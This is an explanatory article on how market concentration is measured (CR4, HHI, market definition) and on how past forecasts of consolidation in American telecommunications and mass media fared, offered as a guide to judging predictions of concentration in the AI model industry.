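# What past forecasts of media and technology consolidation teach about predicting concentration in the AI industry

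## How market concentration is measured and how a forecast of it is scored

Market concentration is the extent to which a few firms hold a market's sales or use. Since the 1980s economists, regulators and critics have tried to predict it for telephone service, mass media, web browsers and web search, and many of those predictions can now be checked against the outcome. In 2023, predictions differed widely for foundation models, the large AI models that a company trains once and that customers adapt to many uses. Jai Vipra and Anton Korinek, in Brookings' *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, saw a tendency towards natural monopoly, meaning a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than several could. That May, Patel and Ahmad (2023) published a leaked Google memo in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*. Its author, whom Fortune (2023) named as Luke Sernau,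 a senior engineer at Google, argued that neither company had a lasting advantage over openly available models. Earlier industries show how forecasts like these tend to fare, but comparing them requires a common measure of concentration and a common way of scoring the forecasts.

### Shares, CR4 and HHI

A firm's market share is its percentage of the market's total, usually total revenue. The four-firm concentration ratio, or CR4, is the combined share of the four largest firms. OpenStax, a textbook publisher, describes concentration ratios as an early tool for gauging monopoly power, and Weinstock (1982), in *Using the Herfindahl Index to Measure Concentration*, called CR4 the most widely accepted measure of concentration in the preceding years. He also pointed out its main defect, that it ignores the relative sizes of the top four. Four firms with 20% each give a CR4 of 80, and so do four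 firms with 65%, 5%, 5% and 5%, although buyers in the second market face one dominant firm and three small ones.

The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, or HHI, deals with this by squaring each firm's percentage share before adding them up. For a market of three firms with shares of 50, 30 and 20:

50² + 30² + 20² = 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800

The CR4 of the same market is 100, as it is for any market with four firms or fewer. The Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (2024) gives the example of a four-firm market with shares of 30, 30, 20 and 20 percent, which has an HHI of 2,600. Both markets have the same CR4, but their HHIs differ by 1,200 points. The HHI ranges from near zero, for a market of many tiny firms, to 10,000 for a monopoly.

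Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same figure, so a market with an HHI of 3,800 is about as concentrated as one with 2.6 equal firms. A firm with a 1% share adds only one point, so missing data on small firms barely matters. This helps in young markets, where nobody has counted the small sellers. A merger raises the index by twice the product of the two firms' shares. If the firms with 30% and 20% above merged, the HHI would rise by 1,200 points, from 3,800 to 5,000.

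The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which share the job of reviewing mergers in the United States, publish guidelines that label markets by their HHI. The Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, part of the 2023 edition, traces the HHI thresholds to 1982. The agencies raised them in 2010 and returned to the original numbers in December 2023.

| Guidelines in force | Moderately concentrated | Highly concentrated | Label for an HHI of 2,000 |
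|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 to 2010 | 1,000 to 1,800 | above 1,800 | high |
| 2010 to December 2023 | 1,500 to 2,500 | above 2,500 | moderate |
| Since December 2023 | 1,000 to 1,800 | above 1,800 | high |

Five firms of equal size have an HHI of 2,000. Because the thresholds changed, such a market was highly concentrated in 2009, moderately concentrated in 2011 and highly concentrated again in 2024, even if its firms' shares stayed the same. A market with an HHI of 3,800 was highly concentrated in all three years. Any market with five or fewer firms is highly concentrated under the current thresholds, because five firms cannot have an HHI below 2,000. Someone who predicts that "a handful" of firms will survive is therefore predicting high concentration, perhaps without intending it as a warning.

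The labels have legal consequences only when firms merge, not when a market concentrates because one firm outgrows the rest. Under the 2023 guidelines, the agencies presume that a merger is illegal if it raises the HHI by more than 100 points and either leaves the market above 1,800 or gives the merged firm a share of more than 30%. The firms can rebut the presumption. Under the Department of Justice's 2010 guidelines, the presumption of harm required an HHI above 2,500 and a rise of more than 200 points.

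The 2023 thresholds still apply in 2026, despite the change of administration. In a memo to staff dated 18 February 2025, *Merger Guidelines*, the new FTC chairman, Andrew Ferguson (2025), sought to clarify the standards for merger review, and the FTC announced that the 2023 guidelines were in effect and would be its framework. Ferguson's stated reason was that rewriting guidelines is slow and expensive and that constant changes damage the agencies' credibility. Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026), a lawyers' guide updated in July 2026, describes the 2023 guidelines as still shaping enforcement.

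### Where the market's edges lie

A firm's market share depends on which sales are counted as part of the market, and that choice often decides disputes about concentration. A firm with 60 units of sales in a market of 100 has a 60% share. If the market also includes a neighbouring product with another 100 units of sales, the same firm has a 30% share.

The outcome of the antitrust case against Meta depended on how the market was defined. The FTC sued the company, then called Facebook, in December 2020 over its purchases of Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014, alleging a monopoly in "personal social networking". On 18 November 2025 a federal judge ruled for Meta. The Federal Bar Association's *Antitrust Trends* (2026) explains that the court held that TikTok and YouTube belonged in the market, and that Meta lacked monopoly power once they were included. The FTC appealed in January 2026,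 and the parties were still filing briefs that summer. TikTok did not exist when Facebook bought Instagram, so no forecaster writing in 2012 could have included it in the market. A forecast should be scored on the market its author had in mind, with a note if the main competition later came from outside that market.

Regulators use the hypothetical monopolist test to define the boundaries of a market. They imagine a single firm controlling every product in a candidate market and ask whether it could profitably impose a small but significant price rise, most often 5%. If too many customers would switch to products outside the candidate market, it is too narrow. The test is hard to apply when the product is free, as web browsers and web search are for most users, because there is no price to raise by 5%.

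The unit of measurement matters as much. The agencies normally use revenue, reasoning that it reflects what customers will pay for. But the Department of Justice's *Calculating Market Shares and Concentration* also allows for unit sales where a cheap product can replace an expensive one, and for numbers of users or frequency of use where price plays little part. The choice of unit can make the same market look evenly split or close to a monopoly. Suppose firm A sells 100 units at $9 and firm B sells 900 units at $1. By revenue, each has 50% of the market and the HHI is 5,000. By units, B has 90% and the HHI is 8,200.

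The HHI also depends on the geographic area measured. If a country has ten equal cities, each served by a different cable company, the national HHI is 1,000, which suggests a competitive market, but the HHI within each city is 10,000. The same problem arises across the layers of a supply chain. Ten rival applications of equal size might all run on one supplier's AI model, giving an HHI of 1,000 for applications and 10,000 for the models beneath them. A forecast that "the industry" will concentrate leaves unclear which of these figures should rise.

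### What makes markets concentrate

Most arguments about future concentration use a few economic ideas. Fixed cost is the cost of creating a product, and marginal cost is the cost of serving one more unit of it. Suppose a firm spends $100 million creating a product and one cent on each request it serves. Its average cost is 11 cents at a billion requests and 2 cents at ten billion. A firm serving ten billion requests could therefore make money charging 5 cents, a price at which a firm serving one billion would lose money. This fall in average cost as output grows is called economies of scale. Vipra and Korinek rest their case mainly on it, because training a model costs a great deal and running it costs comparatively little.

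However, the advantage shrinks as firms grow. In the example, the average cost is 1.1 cents at a hundred billion requests, less than a cent lower than at ten billion. A market big enough to give several firms ten billion requests each can support several firms, unless they respond to its growth by spending more and more on quality, which raises the fixed cost. Much of the dispute over natural monopoly is about whether the fixed cost grows with the market.

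An entry barrier is anything that makes it hard for a new firm to start competing. Vipra and Korinek list scarce talent, data, computing power and intellectual property as barriers. Sunk costs, which a firm cannot recover if it leaves the market, are a separate barrier because a newcomer must be prepared to lose that money.

A network effect exists when a product becomes more useful to each user as more people use it. A telephone, for example, is more useful when it can reach a whole country than when it can reach only ten people. Where the effect is strong, a small lead can grow because each new customer gives the next one a reason to choose the same firm.

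Switching costs are the money, time or data a customer loses by changing supplier. They make current market shares a poor guide to current competition, because many customers may be staying with a choice they made years ago. The merger guidelines therefore suggest looking at revenue from recently won customers in markets with these costs.

Multihoming, the use of several competing suppliers at the same time, works against both network effects and switching costs, since a customer who already uses a rival can easily shift work to it. It also makes concentration harder to measure. If every firm in a survey uses supplier A and 60% also use supplier B, the figures add up to 160%. These figures measure reach, so squaring them does not give a valid HHI, which requires shares of spending or use that sum to 100%.

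A default is the product a user gets without making a choice, such as the browser already installed on a new computer. Changing it may take only a few clicks, so in theory a default is a weak barrier to competition. Much of the evidence on whether users actually switch comes from the histories of browsers and search.

### Marking a forecast

A forecast of concentration is complete when it specifies a market, a measure, the date it was made and the date by which it should come true. Readers can then separately check the direction, size and timing of the change and the identity of the leading firm.

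Suppose a critic writes in 2000 that a market with an HHI of 2,000 will reach 5,000 by 2005, with firm A as the leader. In 2005 the HHI is 3,000. It reaches 5,000 in 2009, and the leader is firm B. The critic correctly predicted that concentration would rise, but overestimated the 2005 HHI by 2,000 points, expected it to reach 5,000 four years too early and named the wrong leader. A single overall grade would hide what the critic got right. A regulator who trusted the forecast would have been right to worry about concentration but would have wasted years pursuing firm A.

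The strongest kind of forecast is that one company will take a market and keep it. Such a forecast is correct if the company achieves durable dominance, which means holding more than half of the market for at least ten years and through at least one major change of technology. The 50% threshold has a precedent in the final 2023 guidelines, which, according to the National Law Review, treat a share above 50% as monopoly power when the agencies assess mergers between a supplier and its customers. A share that large adds more than 2,500 points to the HHI by itself, so a dominated market is highly concentrated under every version of the thresholds. A highly concentrated market may still have no dominant firm, since two firms with exactly 50% each produce an HHI of 5,000 but neither holds more than half.

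The ten years and the change of technology are judgement calls, and a stricter or looser rule would be defensible. Some test of persistence is needed, though, because a firm can hold a high share at one moment in a market that is still being contested. The Department of Justice took this view in 2010, giving more weight to concentration when shares had been stable and noting that even a highly concentrated market can be very competitive if shares swing quickly. The drawback is that we cannot yet use the rule to judge AI. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so a firm whose lead dates from then could not pass before late 2032, and until then a claim of durable dominance in AI models is a forecast.

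Many forecasts lack some part of the complete form. In the executive summary of their paper, Vipra and Korinek anticipate "a single, or a small number of, producers" of leading models and set no date. One producer would mean an HHI of 10,000 and five equal producers would mean 2,000, so only the direction of the forecast can be scored with any confidence. Warnings are even harder to score. A critic who writes that one company will control a market unless the government steps in makes no checkable claim about what happens if the government does step in, and a warning that prompts action may look wrong because it worked.

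Hindsight also distorts scoring. Once the winner is known, a passing remark in an old article looks like a firm prediction, and readers forget the sentences around it that pointed elsewhere. The best protection is to score the published wording and to count as evidence only structural signals, which are features of a market that anyone could have observed when the forecast was made.

Selection bias is the hardest of these problems to fix. Historians study browsers and search because one company came to dominate each, while markets that looked ripe for a monopoly and never got one leave little record. Suppose ten markets became dominated and all ten had strong network effects, but another forty with equally strong network effects stayed competitive. Dominance then followed strong network effects in one market in five. A record of famous cases includes the ten and omits the forty, so it can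 show which features accompanied dominance much better than it can show how often those features lead to it.

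## Telecommunications: forecasts of competition and the return of large carriers

The American government reorganised the telephone industry in 1984 and again in 1996, each time based on a prediction about where competition would appear. Competition did appear, but often in places the planners had not expected. By the end of 2006, two companies descended from the old monopoly had bought back most of its pieces, though a long-distance call still cost far less than it had before the 1984 break-up.

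### The 1984 break-up and the geodesic network

For most of the twentieth century AT&T ran the national long-distance network, made the equipment and owned most of the country's local telephone companies. Cities and later states did much to create this monopoly by giving a single company the exclusive right to serve each local area (Jamison, 2026, *The Telecommunications Act of 1996 at 30*). In 1969 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the national regulator, let a newcomer called MCI run a private microwave link between Chicago and St Louis. By 1975 MCI was in effect selling ordinary long-distance calls. AT&T responded to the competition by denying or delaying connections to its local lines, and the Justice Department sued it in 1974. They settled in 1982, and in 1984 AT&T gave up its local companies, which became seven regional firms known as the "Baby Bells".

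The settlement rested on a forecast that long-distance service and equipment manufacturing could support competition, but that local service, which the designers considered a natural monopoly, could not. They therefore barred the Baby Bells from long-distance service, equipment manufacturing and "information services", and left a federal judge, Harold Greene, to rule on exceptions.

The prediction about long distance held up well. According to the National Academies, more than 100 companies entered the business after the break-up, AT&T's share fell from 100% to 60%, and residential rates fell by about half after adjusting for inflation. The prediction about local service became outdated sooner. Teleport, the first major rival to build local fibre-optic lines, started in 1983, before the break-up took effect.

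In 1987 Peter Huber, an engineer and lawyer, wrote a report for the Justice Department called *The Geodesic Network*. He argued that the shape of the telephone network depended on the relative cost of switches, which route calls, and the lines between them. While switches were expensive, it made sense to have few of them and run long lines into each, so the network looked like a pyramid with AT&T's largest switches at the top. Microelectronics was making switches cheaper. Once they cost less than the lines they saved, engineers would place many small ones near users and link them directly, like the struts of a geodesic dome. Huber expected this kind of network to replace the pyramid.

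Huber was right about the engineering, and the internet is built much as he described. But a network's ownership can't be reliably inferred from its shape, since three companies can own thousands of switches. Anyone who read his forecast as predicting a low HHI would have been badly wrong about the carriers that sell internet access.

### How the 1996 act was meant to work

By the early 1990s the Baby Bells wanted to sell long-distance service, which was more profitable than local service and easy to add to their existing lines. The long-distance companies were paying the local companies access charges for every call that began or ended on a local line. Jamison puts these charges at roughly 45% of long-distance costs, with a mark-up of several hundred percent. Congress tried to satisfy both sides with the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which let each into the other's market.

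Local companies lost their exclusive territories and had to interconnect with any rival, which meant exchanging calls. This removed the network effect as a barrier, since a newcomer with ten customers could offer them calls to everyone. The local companies also had to let rivals resell their services and lease parts of their networks, such as the wire into a house. The FCC based the rent on the estimated cost of providing each part efficiently and largely disregarded what the Bell company had actually spent. A rival could in theory win customers on leased lines first and build its own later. In return, a Bell company could sell long-distance service in its own region once the FCC agreed that its local market was open.

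When President Clinton signed the Telecommunications Act of 1996, he said it would open competition between local, long-distance and cable companies. Cable and telephone companies did eventually enter each other's markets, and many households can now choose between them for broadband. Mutual entry by local and long-distance companies failed. *The End of the Road for Long-Distance Companies…and Most Telecom Regulation* (Crandall, 2005) reports that the new local carriers were collapsing in large numbers by late 2000 or early 2001. Regulators did not approve the last of the Bells' long-distance applications until 2003.

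Crandall, an economist and persistent critic of the leasing rules, blames the entrants' product. An entrant that leased a Bell company's entire local network could offer only the Bell company's service under another name. It could not improve the service, and regulators and judges kept changing the rent it paid. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who contributed a chapter to Jamison's volume, counts 1,575 pages and 6,770 footnotes in three of the FCC's main orders. In 1999 the Supreme Court largely upheld the agency's authority, but Justice Scalia called the act "a model of ambiguity". Federal courts struck down later versions of the leasing rules, and in 2004 the government stopped defending them.

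The litigation kept the rules unsettled, so nobody can say for certain that entrants would have failed under stable ones. But whatever the courts decided, leasing copper wires could not help entrants compete for the long-distance calls that customers were starting to make on mobile phones.

The Bell companies did not seriously try to enter each other's territory either, despite promises made at the time of the break-up (Bradner, 2006). They merged instead. The FTC reported that the number of communications mergers notified to the government had risen by almost 50% since 1995, and that their total value had grown eightfold, to more than $266 billion.

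### Hundt's "unthinkable" merger

The largest merger under discussion in 1997 would have joined AT&T to SBC, formerly Southwestern Bell and by then the biggest of the Bell companies. The press valued it at $50 billion. AT&T's chairman, Robert Allen, had called such a deal "not unthinkable". On 19 June the FCC's chairman, Reed Hundt, a former antitrust lawyer, answered him in a speech at the Brookings Institution, *Thinking About Why Some Communications Mergers are Unthinkable* (Hundt, 1997). He said a merger between AT&T and a Bell company was unthinkable under the antitrust laws.

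In *Hundt Calls "Hypothetical" AT&T/SWB Merger "Unthinkable"*, the trade paper RCR Wireless reported the market shares behind Hundt's reasoning. AT&T had about 70% of residential long-distance service and 40% of the business market, and a Bell company could expect to win 20% to 30% of long distance once regulators let it in. AT&T had said it could take a third of local service. Hundt counted these expected shares as if the companies already held them, under an antitrust doctrine about firms that would compete if the rules allowed it. In one of his examples, a Bell company earned 60% of all telephone revenue in a state and AT&T earned 20%. Merging those two would raise the HHI by 2 × 60 × 20 = 2,400 points, 24 times the increase that triggers today's presumption of illegality.

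The arithmetic was sound, but it depended on a prediction that AT&T would become a serious local competitor. Hundt said he found it hard to imagine a more effective entrant across the local market, Aversa reported for the Associated Press in *FCC Wary Of Telephone Merger*.

Others were already drawing the opposite conclusion from the same talks. Stephen Messer, a researcher at Columbia University, said in the *Los Angeles Times* article *AT&T-SBC Deal* that AT&T seemed to have decided it could compete locally only by buying the local monopoly. "If AT&T can't compete, how can anyone else compete?" he asked. William Baxter, who had led the government's case for the break-up, saw "Ma Bell all over again". FCC commissioner James Quello noted in *Press Statement of Commissioner James H. Quello* (1997), issued on the day of the speech, that a chairman's personal opinion did not necessarily represent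 the commission's. He promised to keep an open mind if the merger came before the commission, but it never did because the companies dropped the talks.

### The fibre boom and the bankruptcies

AT&T tried to reach local customers by other means. It bought Teleport for about $11 billion and two cable companies for $110 billion, hoping to carry telephone calls over the cable lines. When that did not work, it sold the cable systems to Comcast at a large loss. It also spun off its mobile business. In his chapter of the 2026 volume, Hundt writes that AT&T should have used the cable lines for internet access.

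Meanwhile the long-distance companies were building for a surge in internet traffic. Hundt recalls a widespread belief in the late 1990s that traffic was doubling every three to six months, when the true figure was closer to twelve. Over three years, traffic grows 8-fold if it doubles every twelve months, 64-fold if it doubles every six, and 4,096-fold if it doubles every three. A company that planned for doubling every six months would therefore have had eight times the capacity it needed after three years.

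According to Crandall, AT&T spent about $50 billion on new facilities and Teleport between 1996 and 2003. In 2005 it agreed to sell its remaining business to SBC for $16 billion, with SBC also taking on about $9 billion of debt. WorldCom and MCI, which it bought in 1998, reported $45 billion of capital spending over the same period. WorldCom went bankrupt in July 2002, and Crandall expected what was left of it to sell for $7 billion or $8 billion. Accounting fraud triggered the bankruptcy, but he thinks overinvestment would have bankrupted the company anyway, because long-distance revenues were falling by 10% to 15% a year.

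Heavy spending did not protect the leading carriers from poorer rivals in the 1990s, because investors funded the rivals too, and all of them laid fibre along similar routes. Carrying one more call over finished fibre costs almost nothing, so each owner of spare capacity had a reason to cut its price. When owners went bankrupt, the cables stayed in the ground, and whoever bought them cheaply could charge less than the company that had paid to lay them. Hundt warns that the same mistake may be under way in AI data centres. The long-distance networks ended up with companies that already had the customers. SBC bought AT&T, and Verizon, another Bell descendant, bought MCI.

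### What changed between 1997 and 2006

The FCC approved both deals in October 2005. SBC adopted the AT&T name, and in March 2006 it agreed to buy BellSouth, another of the original seven, for $67 billion. Hundt reacted very differently to this deal. *Reed Hundt on Telecom Mergers* (2006), a post on the blog Technology Liberation Front, set his old speech beside two new quotations. He had told the *Wall Street Journal* that the deal was "so predictable as to not attract a great deal of questioning", and he had compared the industry in the *Washington Post* to American football, where with linemen, "most important, you want 'em big".

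The blog mocked him but conceded that he had a point. Mobile plans with free national calls had taken business from long distance, internet calling had arrived, and the Bells' copper wires were losing customers to cable. Hundt's 1997 assumption that AT&T would be the Bells' main rival had also proved wrong. Cable and mobile companies had become the strong entrants into local telephone service, while AT&T had reduced itself to a shrinking long-distance business. A merger in 1997 would have removed the rival Hundt expected, but by 2005 little of AT&T remained, and the long-distance market in which he had calculated its share was disappearing.

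His change of mind did not extend to all telephone mergers. When AT&T tried to buy T-Mobile in March 2011, Hundt called the deal "the defining test" of the Obama administration's antitrust policy, in a television interview noted by PRIVACY Forum's *AT&T's Acquisition of T-Mobile* (2011). The government sued to block the deal, and AT&T abandoned it.

Not everyone accepted in 2006 that the market had changed. When the Justice Department cleared the BellSouth deal without conditions that October, Jonathan Adelstein, a Democratic FCC commissioner, called the decision "a reckless abandonment" of the department's duty (RCR Wireless, 2006). The FCC approved the deal with conditions in December. Adelstein's colleague Michael Copps doubted that Congress had intended this run of mergers in 1996.

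Two forecasts from that spring can now be checked. Baldwin and Bosley (2006), in *Declaration of Susan M. Baldwin and Sarah M. Bosley*, written for New Jersey's consumer advocate, warned of a trend towards an oligopoly controlled by the Bells. The economists Winston and Crandall (2006), in *The AT&T/BellSouth Merger*, saw no threat to competition. They expected Verizon Wireless, Sprint and T-Mobile to keep competing with AT&T's mobile business, and they were right for fourteen years. They also correctly expected cable to keep taking telephone customers, but Google never built the citywide wireless network in San Francisco that they listed among the coming rivals. Baldwin and Bosley were right that a few firms would dominate, and two of today's three large mobile carriers are descended from the Bells, but T-Mobile is not.

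### Fewer mobile carriers and lower prices

Mobile service began as a duopoly, with two licensed companies in each area that kept their prices high and roughly equal. The FCC intended its auctions of 1994 and 1995 to end the duopoly. The staff of FCC chairman Reed Hundt limited how much spectrum one company could buy, so that every area would have between five and seven new licence winners. Hundt predicted that five competing companies could not agree on a price. The largest auction sold 99 licences to 18 bidders for $7 billion.

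| Period | Carriers | HHI if all were the same size |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1990s | 2 in each area | 5,000 |
| Auction plan, 1994–95 | 5 to 7 winners in each area | 2,000 to 1,429 |
| 2006 | 4 national | 2,500 |
| Since April 2020 | 3 large national | 3,333 |

The right-hand column is only a guide, since carriers differ in size and regional companies hold some customers. The FCC's annual wireless reports give an average HHI across local markets of 2,151 in 2003 and 2,848 at the end of 2008. Concentration therefore fell steeply from the duopoly of the early 1990s and then rose again. The FCC dropped its limit on spectrum holdings in 2003, and the largest mergers of the decade followed within two years.

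The most recent change came when T-Mobile bought Sprint in April 2020. As a condition, the government had Dish, a satellite television company, acquire some of Sprint's customers and build a fourth network. When the think tank ICLE argued for T-Mobile's later purchase of the regional carrier UScellular, it still listed Dish's parent, EchoStar, as a national rival along with AT&T, Verizon and the cable companies. The case for counting EchoStar weakened in August 2025, when it agreed to sell much of its spectrum to AT&T. T-Mobile completed its purchase of UScellular's wireless business the same month. The industry is highly concentrated but has no dominant firm, since none of the three large carriers has half of the national market.

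Prices, however, fell for most of this period. Winston and Crandall pointed out that by 2006 most Americans paid nothing extra for long-distance calls made on a mobile phone in the evening or at the weekend. The official price index for mobile service roughly halved from 1997 to 2023 (FCC 2024). Part of that fall comes from how the index is calculated, because statisticians can treat a bigger data allowance at the same monthly charge as a price cut.

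The mergers may still have left prices higher than they would have been with one more competitor, even if improving technology lowered them every year. Public Knowledge (2024), a consumer group, cited a report that American mobile prices were very high after T-Mobile bought Sprint. Evidence from before that merger also suggests that competition helped customers. In 2018 a post on Technology Liberation Front noted that regulators had blocked mergers among the four national carriers since about 2011, and that competition had recently become fiercer, with larger data allowances and unlimited plans.

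Winston and Crandall point out that American telephone rates in 2006, after the break-up of AT&T, were no lower than those in most other rich countries, which had kept their national telephone companies whole. If that is right, much of the fall in prices would have happened without the break-up. A forecaster therefore cannot conclude from falling prices in a young industry that it will stay competitive.

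### Two readings after thirty years

Hundt and his critics reviewed the record again in 2026, in the volume Jamison edited for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets. Both sides agree that the swap between local and long-distance companies failed and that the act's categories were already breaking down as Congress wrote them, but they disagree about what went right.

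Hundt credits active government, which he says aimed to pick winning industries but not winning firms. His FCC designed the auctions and stopped the Bells from charging for dial-up internet connections. It also set the price that a mobile company paid to connect a call to a landline at about a tenth of a cent a minute, which gave new mobile companies the benefit of the Bells' huge customer base almost for free. He writes that European regulators protected their old telephone companies on connection charges, and that mobile service grew more slowly there.

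He also admits that his FCC was wrong to expect cheap production and transmission to prevent monopoly shares in any market, including the market for people's attention. It overlooked how much more valuable a platform becomes as it gains users, an effect that helped Google and Meta become dominant.

Jamison and Thierer credit the removal of barriers. They argue that the leasing rules produced lawsuits and short-lived companies, while mobile and internet services, which the act left mostly alone, flourished. Thierer considers this restraint the best thing about the act. Jamison sees the mergers as the natural result of dismantling an industry structure that the law had frozen for decades.

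Mobile service is the strongest example for both sides, but it also counts against each. Jamison is right that the 1996 act hardly affected it. But the FCC had already shaped the market under a 1993 law, with ownership limits and a regulated connection price. T-Mobile, which Hundt considers the best performer among the new digital companies, survived as a separate firm because the government opposed its sale in 2011. However, Hundt planned for five to seven competitors, and only three remain. His rules seem to have been much better at starting competition than at preserving it once his successors lifted them.

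Hundt and Jamison also disagree about AI. Hundt wants a bipartisan Artificial Intelligence Commission whose duties would include watching for consolidation and applying what he calls prudent antitrust policy. Jamison expects such an agency to write rules around current types of models and their uses, and to find, as the FCC did with long distance, that those categories no longer exist by the time the rules take effect.

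## Mass media: the forecast of a handful of owners

The telephone forecasts came mostly from officials who had to approve or block particular deals. The best-known forecast about mass media (newspapers, magazines, books, film, radio and television) came from a journalist, Ben Bagdikian, who worked in newspapers for thirty years and later ran the journalism school at Berkeley. His 1983 book *The Media Monopoly* warned that the chiefs of 50 corporations controlled "more than half the information and ideas that reach 220 million Americans". The media watchdog group FAIR reprinted the passage in *Media Monopoly Revisited*. Bagdikian's *The New Media Monopoly* (2004) put the number of controlling companies at five: Time Warner, Viacom, News Corporation, Disney and the German publisher Bertelsmann.

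### How Bagdikian counted owners

In *The Media Brokers*, Bagdikian (1987) listed the largest companies in each medium that together had at least half of the business. The lists had 15 companies in daily newspapers, ten in books, six in magazines, four in film and three in television. Some companies appeared on more than one list, so the 38 entries came to 29 companies. For 1981 he had counted 46.

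This number can fall even if no medium becomes more concentrated. Suppose four media of equal size are each split evenly among five companies, for a total of 20 owners. If five conglomerates each buy one company in every medium, the number of owners drops to five, but the HHI within each medium stays at 2,000 and a reader still has five newspaper publishers to choose from. Bagdikian was worried about political power, though, and his count makes sense for that purpose. He thought newspapers and broadcasters used to watch each other's lobbying and stopped once they had the same owners, a change that the HHI of a single medium does not measure.

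In the same article he wrote that if mergers continued at their current rate, one company would control all the major media by the 1990s. He did not consider this inevitable, but he thought it quite possible that half a dozen companies would own the most powerful outlets by then. Some media executives made similar forecasts. An investment banker liked to quote a client who expected six conglomerates by 2000. The British publisher Robert Maxwell said in 1984 that only ten global communications companies would be left in ten years, and he expected to run one of them. He died in 1991, and his business empire collapsed within weeks.

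Extending the decline in a straight line gives roughly the one-company figure. The count fell by 17 in five years, and at that pace 29 companies would have become one by about 1994. If the count had kept falling by the same percentage instead, it would have reached six in about 2003. Bagdikian's 2000 edition counted six, according to the advocacy page *Links and Resources on Media Reform*, so by his count the half-dozen forecast came true roughly on schedule.

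However, *The Digital Media Oligarchy* (Scialla, 2026) reports that FAIR counted 20 companies when it repeated Bagdikian's analysis in 2011. The number of controlling companies is unlikely to have risen from five to 20 in seven years. It seems more likely that Bagdikian had changed what he was counting, from every company needed to reach half of each medium to the few biggest conglomerates.

### What the five companies owned in 2004

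In *PhD Heal Thyself* (2013), Eli Noam, an economist at Columbia Business School, added up five companies' shares of revenue in 2004 to check the claim that they owned most American media.

| Medium | Combined share of the five companies |
|---|---|
| Trade and paperback books | 34.5% |
| All books | 19.1% |
| Magazines | 18% |
| Television stations | 13.6% |
| Cable operators | 12.2% |
| Radio stations | 12% |
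| Newspapers | 1% |

None of these is close to half, but the list leaves out film studios and national television networks, where the five were strongest. Wilson Quarterly's *Who Owns the Media?* summarises a rebuttal by Jack Shafer, the press critic of *Slate*, who said the five owned four major film studios, five broadcast networks and nearly 60 cable channels. Only News Corporation owned major newspapers. Bagdikian's claim was therefore much closer to the truth for television entertainment than for the press.

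He also accepted that the number of media outlets had risen from 25,000 to 37,000 since his first edition. East Bay Express' *Rethinking the Media Monopoly* reported his argument that reruns and syndication filled many of them with the same material. His critics thought viewers had far more choice than before, whoever owned the channels.

Lawrence Lessig, a law professor who writes about the internet, made a more extreme forecast in *Free Culture* (2004). The FCC had voted in June 2003 to relax its limits on media ownership, and Lessig wrote that most people expected just three companies to control more than 85% of the media within a few years. A federal appeals court suspended the new rules before they took effect, so the forecast's starting assumption failed. Even allowing for that, the forecast was far off. By Noam's figures, the five largest companies had about 23% of mass-media revenue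 at the time, and three companies would have needed almost four times that share to reach 85%.

Noam also disputes Lessig's statement that the two largest broadcasters took 74% of revenue in most markets, and gives the true figure as 47.9% for local television. But Lessig was discussing radio in that passage, so the television figure does not refute his statement.

### The reply that the internet had settled the matter

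In a survey of media ownership published in 2000, Benjamin Compaine and Douglas Gomery thought the word "Internet" could end the argument over media concentration. They calculated a Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), a measure of market concentration, of 268 for the media as a whole. That was up from 205 in 1986, but still about what 37 companies of equal size would produce. In 2005 the policy analyst Adam Thierer wrote that the media sky had "never been brighter" and that there were "no clouds". He was judging quality and choice, which market shares can't confirm or refute.

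Compaine and Gomery reached such a low figure by treating all media as one market. Edwin Baker, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, objected that different kinds of content and means of delivery, such as novels and cable connections, cannot replace one another.

In the four-media example, each medium has an HHI of 2,000. If a researcher pools them into one market, the 20 original owners have 5% each and the HHI is only 500. Once five conglomerates have bought everything, each has 20% and the pooled HHI rises to 2,000. Pooling therefore hides concentration within each medium but captures the cross-ownership that troubled Bagdikian, while averaging the separate markets does the reverse.

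### Noam's hundred industries

Noam measured concentration in separate markets. He collected about 25 years of revenue data for one hundred American information industries, from newspapers and film to microcomputers and internet service. He calculated the CR4 and HHI of each and then took weighted averages for four sectors: mass media, telecommunications, the internet and information technology.

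The average HHI for mass media was 524 in 1984, 929 in 2001 and 1,121 in 2004. This rise is equivalent to a typical medium going from about 19 equal-sized companies to about nine. Most of it came after 1996. The five largest companies' share of all mass-media revenue rose from 10% in 1988 to 23% in 2001, then levelled off. With internet media included, the share rose from 10% to 20% over the same period.

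Bagdikian was right about the direction, and the optimists of the early 2000s were explaining away a real trend. But an HHI of 1,121 was only just above the threshold for a moderately concentrated market under the guidelines then in force. The top five companies in telecommunications held 55.7% of their sector, and the top five in information technology held 36.9%. Mass media, which drew the loudest protests, was still less concentrated than either.

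Noam's national averages could also hide local monopolies. Bagdikian pointed out in 1987 that 98% of the cities with a daily newspaper had one.

### Why concentration falls and then climbs

Noam explains these movements with two features of an industry that often get confused. The barrier to entry, in his account, is mainly the size of the fixed cost, while economies of scale depend on how large that cost is relative to the marginal cost. A new technology can lower the barrier and strengthen the economies of scale at the same time, as in this invented example:

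| | Old technology | New technology |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed cost | $50 million | $10 million |
| Marginal cost | $1.00 | $0.01 |
| Average cost at 10 million units | $6.00 | $1.01 |
| Average cost at 100 million units | $1.50 | $0.11 |
| Small firm's cost as a multiple of the large firm's | 4 | 9 |

Starting up now costs a fifth of what it did, so newcomers arrive and the HHI falls. Competition then pushes prices down towards cost. At a price of 20 cents, a company selling 100 million units makes a good profit, while one selling 10 million loses 81 cents on each. Small companies close or sell out to larger ones, and the HHI rises again. Noam expects it to end up higher than it began, because being small is a greater handicap than it was under the old technology.

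Concentration rises when scale economies and barriers to entry both rise, and falls when both fall. If barriers rise while scale economies weaken, concentration rises and then falls. Noam thinks scale economies matter more in the long run, so he draws the cycles around an upward trend.

His data only partly support this. Concentration in telecommunications, the internet and information technology followed a U shape between 1984 and 2004, and Aronson (2010), reviewing Noam's book, describes this as its central finding about the industries outside mass media. Concentration in mass media rose without first dipping. Noam says that most of the hundred industries became more concentrated over the period, yet the information sector as a whole was still less concentrated in 2004 than in 1984, the year AT&T broke up.

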